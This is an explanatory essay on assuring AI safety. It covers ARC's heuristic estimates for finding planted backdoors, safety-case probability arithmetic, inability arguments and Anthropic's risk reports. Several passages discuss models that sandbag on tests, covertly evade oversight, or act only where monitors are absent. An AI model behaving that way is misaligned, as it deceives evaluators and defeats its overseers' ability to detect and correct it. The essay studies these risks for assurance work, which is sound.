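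ARC proposes using the full record that developers have of a model's training, because someone who watched a backdoor being planted could see the secret key. Gabriel Wu suggests starting with random weights, which need no explanation, and adding to the explanation after each training step. Each step changes the weights only slightly, so it may be too small to hide a complete backdoor. ARC conjectures that this would take about as much computation as the training itself. Nobody has shown how to do it, and it would not help with a model whose early training nobody recorded in this way. ARC's researcher says in the 2026 overview that the group doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

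It is also unclear how much there is to explain. A model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" because its training text did, and the weights contain no deeper reason. An estimator has to accept many such facts without explanation. But if it also accepted "the model behaves well when asked to" without explanation, it would miss the deception it was built to find. Gabriel Wu's partial and still informal answer is that an explanation needs to cover only the structure that the model relies on to achieve its goals.

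Real inputs pose a related problem, because we cannot learn from a network's weights how often people ask for help with homework. ARC's researcher accepts sampling to estimate such frequencies, arguing that training may have shaped the model to fool us but nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. This argument is less convincing when some of the data come from attackers.

Members of Hilton's audience asked why a low probability on one distribution should be reassuring about another, and whether real threats would involve long interactions instead of a single bad input. Hilton replied that developers would have to search for dangerous distributions, much as they now search for dangerous inputs, and that the method would eventually have to cover whole interactions, including any programs the model runs. Hilton agreed that this sounds "scarily ambitious". The method also requires a definition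 of catastrophe, for which ARC's proposals often assume a program that recognises catastrophic outputs. A model more capable than that program might deceive it.

### Whether an estimate can support "must"

A heuristic estimate can't show that a network must behave a certain way, because a further argument may change the estimate. A proof checker rejects invalid steps, but Gabriel Wu points out that heuristic estimators have no similar safeguard. Someone who selects the arguments carefully might be able to produce almost any estimate. ARC doesn't require the estimator to check its explanation, because it expects accuracy to come from the process that produced the explanation. A regulator who received only the network and the explanation would have to trust that process.

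An estimate of 10^−18 is not a probabilistic guarantee either, unless someone has proved a limit on its error. The theorem of Wu and colleagues limits the average squared error over random networks. If the square root of that average is e, at most 1% of the networks can have an error above 10e. But the theorem doesn't give a value of e for a particular width, and it doesn't cover trained networks. ARC's conjecture about training would extend such a limit to trained networks, but only as an average over random seeds, so the error could still be large for the one model that a company deploys.

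Structural estimates could still change what developers do. If an estimate revealed a branch for the year 2032, developers would have a reason to remove that branch, however many tests the model had passed. If they found an input that triggered it, they would have a counterexample and would no longer need the estimate as evidence. An explanation may also become complete enough to serve as a proof. The 23-bit explanation of ARC's circuit, for example, proves that the circuit must output TRUE. Someone who had noticed only the final OR gate would have estimated that it outputs TRUE 75% of the time.

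## Combining proofs and tests in a safety case

A hospital that wants to use a dosing device might have a proof about the device's neural network, test results for the device, and doctors' views on how well the model of the body fits real patients. A safety case combines this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the first formal safety cases to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries followed, including aviation, car making and health care.

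The author of a safety case starts with a top claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. For the dosing device, the top claim might be that it never takes a patient above the safe drug level. This follows from three smaller claims:

1. The network keeps the level safe in the mathematical model of the patient (supported by a proof).
2. The device computes the same function as the network in the proof (supported by tests and inspection).
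3. Real patients never reach a higher level than the model predicts (supported by measurements and medical judgement).

The step from these claims to the top one is deductive, but the claims are uncertain. Suppose the engineers give them a 1%, 6% and 3% chance of being false. The chance that at least one is false is then at most the sum, 10%, even if the doubts are related, so the top claim is at least 90% probable. This lower bound falls quickly as an argument gets longer. With fifty claims that are each 99% probable, it is only 50%.

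### The probability of never failing

The 90% here is a probability of perfection, not a failure rate. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) calls software perfect if it will never have a critical failure, however long it is used. The claim can cover only one kind of failure, so a dosing network could be perfect with respect to overdoses and still underdose many patients.

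Let p be the probability that a system is perfect, and q its failure rate per use if it isn't. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give the probability that it survives n independent uses without failing:

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)^n

The first term doesn't depend on n. With p = 99%, the chance of any failure is at most 1%, whether the system runs ten times or a billion times. By contrast, a system with a failure rate of 10^−6 will fail about 1,000 times in 10^9 uses. Over only 1,000 uses, though, the same rate gives a 0.1% chance of failure, which is below the 1% bound.

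Any particular system either has a fault or doesn't, so p is a degree of belief. Rushby and colleagues suggest basing it on experience by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met the same standard would ever fail because of a certain type of flaw.

Perfection also protects against attackers in a way that a failure rate doesn't, because a perfect system has no bad input for them to find. But *Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, defines perfection only for a specific operating environment. A language model under plain sampling can't be perfect, because softmax gives every forbidden string a nonzero probability. Only a system that adds something to the model, such as a mask, could be perfect in this sense.

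### What clean tests add

If d is the initial doubt about perfection, Bayes' rule gives the doubt that remains after n clean tests:

d(1 − q)^n / (1 − d + d(1 − q)^n)

If we are 90% confident at the start that the system is perfect, d is 10%. A faulty system that fails once in 1,000 uses would pass 3,000 tests only about 5% of the time, so passing them all cuts the doubt to about 0.5%. If a faulty system would instead fail once in a million uses, it would pass the same tests 99.7% of the time, and the doubt would fall only from 10% to 9.97%. Cutting it to 0.5% would take 3 million tests without a failure.

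This remaining doubt matters more the longer people use the system. Over 1,000 doses, a fault that occurs once in a million doses adds a 0.01% chance of failure (10% × 0.1%). Over a billion doses, the fault would almost certainly occur if present, so the chance of failure is close to 10%.

Because q is usually unknown, Rushby and colleagues use whichever value gives the worst prediction. Then someone who starts with a 90% belief in perfection and sees 1,000 flights without failure can expect the next 9,000 to be free of failure with a probability of at least 93%. The figure is only 10% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer, who begins with no idea of the failure rate, so most of the confidence in the first case comes from the prior belief.

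Rushby and colleagues think this may explain how aircraft certification works. Flight tests might cover 1,000 flights, while an aircraft type may make 100 million or more in its lifetime. But regulators first need confidence only in the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the first six months. If those months pass without a failure, that record supports confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months. This approach is harder with AI models, because developers often replace a model within months, and the new one has no record of its own.

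A single critical failure reduces belief in a component's perfection to zero, though a claimed failure rate may still hold. Littlewood and Rushby therefore require engineers to replace the whole component if testing or verification reveals a fault at this stage.

### Proof as a source of prior belief

A formal proof can supply much of the initial 90%, but not 100%, because even a valid proof may rest on a faulty specification. For very simple, heavily analysed software, Littlewood and Rushby consider a probability of imperfection between 10^−2 and 10^−4 credible, though they say nobody has experience of assessing such numbers. UK assessors commonly reject any claim below about 10^−4 or 10^−5 for a whole system, however good the evidence.

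An incident in 2005 illustrates why Littlewood and Rushby keep some doubt about a system even after a proof. On a flight from Hong Kong to London, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could control the pumps, and the aircraft relied on the one it rated as healthier. That computer produced the right commands but could no longer send them. A separate unit could detect low fuel, but the system used its warning only if both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby blame a conceptual flaw in how the requirements defined a healthy computer. A proof that every component met its requirements would not have revealed this flaw.

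Tests can remove some of the doubts that a proof leaves. In the dosing example, the largest doubt was the 6% chance that the device computes a different function, perhaps because someone loaded the wrong file of averages. Such a crude error might produce an unsafe dose once in 100 uses, in which case 3,000 clean tests would practically rule it out. If the other 4% concerns faults that produce an unsafe dose once in a million uses, the tests would hardly affect it, and the total doubt would fall from 10% to about 4.2%. The tests also have to be independent of the proof's assumptions. If the simulated patients have the same wrong volume of distribution as the proof, the device will pass however wrong the volume is.

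### A tested system with a proved guard

Littlewood and Rushby developed the idea of possible perfection for systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. Their example was the Sizewell B nuclear power station. Its main protection system has about 100,000 lines of code, and its designers had to show that it fails at most once in 1,000 demands. A much simpler hard-wired system can also shut the reactor down.

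Engineers can't just multiply the failure rates of two such systems, since the same demands may be difficult for both. But they can multiply a failure rate by a probability of imperfection. If channel A fails on a share p_A of demands and channel B is imperfect with probability p_B, then

P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Both channels can fail on a demand only if A fails on it and B is imperfect. Once p_A is known, whether B has a flaw gives no information about whether A will fail on that demand, so the probability that both fail is at most p_A × p_B. This bound is cautious because it assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. With p_A = 10^−3 and p_B = 10^−2, the product is 10^−5. Littlewood and Rushby add another 10^−5 for mistakes that affect both channels, such as a misunderstood requirement, for a total of about 2 × 10^−5. Supporting that figure by testing alone,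 with 95% confidence, would take about 150,000 demands without a failure.

A could be a large network with a measured failure rate, and B could be a proved dose cap. Attackers can choose inputs on which A always fails, so the bound under attack is p_B alone, or 1% in this example. A safety filter that is itself a large neural network can't serve as B, because nobody could plausibly claim that it never fails.

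### Arguments from inability

Developers often argue that their most capable AI models are safe because the models can't do something dangerous. In 2024, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a template for such "inability" arguments about offensive cyber capabilities. The deductive part is that a model that can't do X can't cause harm by doing X. The evidence that the model can't do X is that it failed when evaluators tried to make it do X.

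Evidence that a model lacks an ability depends on how thoroughly evaluators tried to elicit it. They choose the prompts, the tools, any extra training and the amount of computation the model may use. AISI reported in 2026 that raising the usual limits on computation changes the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve. In a pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 had only weak abilities to deceive on complex tasks, but added: "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities."

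Suppose evaluators think there is a 50% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and let e be the chance that their tests would reveal the ability if it existed. If the tests don't reveal it and e is 90%, the probability that the model has it drops to 9%. If e is 50%, the probability drops only to 33%. Running the same test 100 times won't raise e much if every run lacks the same necessary tool. Repetition may not help against sandbagging either, in which a model deliberately does badly, because a model that recognises tests could do it every time. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting sandbagging, and results of this kind could help evaluators estimate e.

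An inability argument also applies only to the model that evaluators tested. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that new models solved an AISI test that their predecessor had failed every time.

### The objection from safety engineering

Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without most of the practice behind it. In older industries, engineers begin a safety case early in development and keep revising it until the system goes out of service. Safety cases for frontier AI tend to address whether a finished model is safe to release, and often rely on evaluators having found nothing wrong. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not simply because they don't crash in tests.

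They also find gaps in the arguments themselves. One inability template cites evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, but gives no argument connecting the two. The missing premise would have to be something like the claim that e is high.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that safety cases have bad effects on how people reason and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risks, and that the danger is "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves a decision already made.

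Rushby and colleagues' formula supports the complaint about late testing, because evidence from development sets the prior, and without a good prior, no feasible number of tests can settle doubts about rare failures. Aviation has decades of experience with software developed to known standards. But nobody has a comparable record of how often a given training method produces a model that never fails catastrophically, so evidence about the training process can't yet support a high prior for frontier models.

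Feakins and colleagues sketch an illustrative safety case in which the top claim is that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Under it are two hazards, deceptive behaviour and help with weapons of mass destruction, each with controls before, during and after deployment. Deducing the top claim from the control of these two hazards depends on a judgement that there are no others.

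### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's reports on its own models contain arguments of the same kind. The *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, begins its argument about sabotage with prior expectations based on earlier models and training incentives, then turns to tests of the current model. The August edition is more formal. Its argument about misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what the developers intend) covers Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal model. An outsider summarises this argument in *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*.

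The report first splits the expected harm according to whether the misalignment arose naturally or someone engineered it, and whether the harm follows one of eight listed pathways. It then splits the harm from natural misalignment that follows a listed pathway into three types, depending on whether the misalignment is already known, unknown and pervasive, or unknown and limited to certain contexts. For each type, the expected harm is the product of three factors, which are roughly how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would cause, and how much of that harm would go unprevented.

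| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| The categories cover every case | Deductive |
| Expected harm is the product of the three factors | Deductive |
| Some misalignment exists | Observed |
| The models probably can't evade oversight covertly | Judged, as an inability argument |
| Severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely | Judged, mainly because nobody has seen it |
| Monitors would catch at least one of many attempts | Statistical in form, with judged inputs |
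| The eight pathways leave out little risk | Judged |
| Engineered misalignment poses little risk | Judged |

If monitors catch 30% of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, the monitors have a 97% chance of catching at least one of ten. But if the model acts only where it isn't monitored, they are no more likely to catch one of ten attempts than to catch a single attempt.

The claim about covert ability matters most, because several of the others depend on it. Not having seen severe misalignment is reassuring only if a model couldn't have hidden it. Suppose that hidden misalignment has a 1% probability and a 1% chance of not being prevented, for a combined probability of one in 10,000. If there is also a 5% chance that the models can evade oversight, and both factors would then be 50%, the overall probability rises to about 1.3%, more than 100 times as high. The multiplication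 is valid in both cases, but separate estimates of the factors can all be wrong for the same reason.

Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the August edition raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. Both ratings are judgements rather than proved bounds.

The February edition concluded that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research and development was very low. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed that section with access to some unpublished material. In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers criticise the report's analytical rigour and write that they "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". The conclusion could still be true. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*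 (2026), a commentary on the later edition, by August Anthropic rated this risk "low" with less conviction, because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. Once a model passes every test of an ability, evaluators can no longer use those tests to argue that it lacks the ability.
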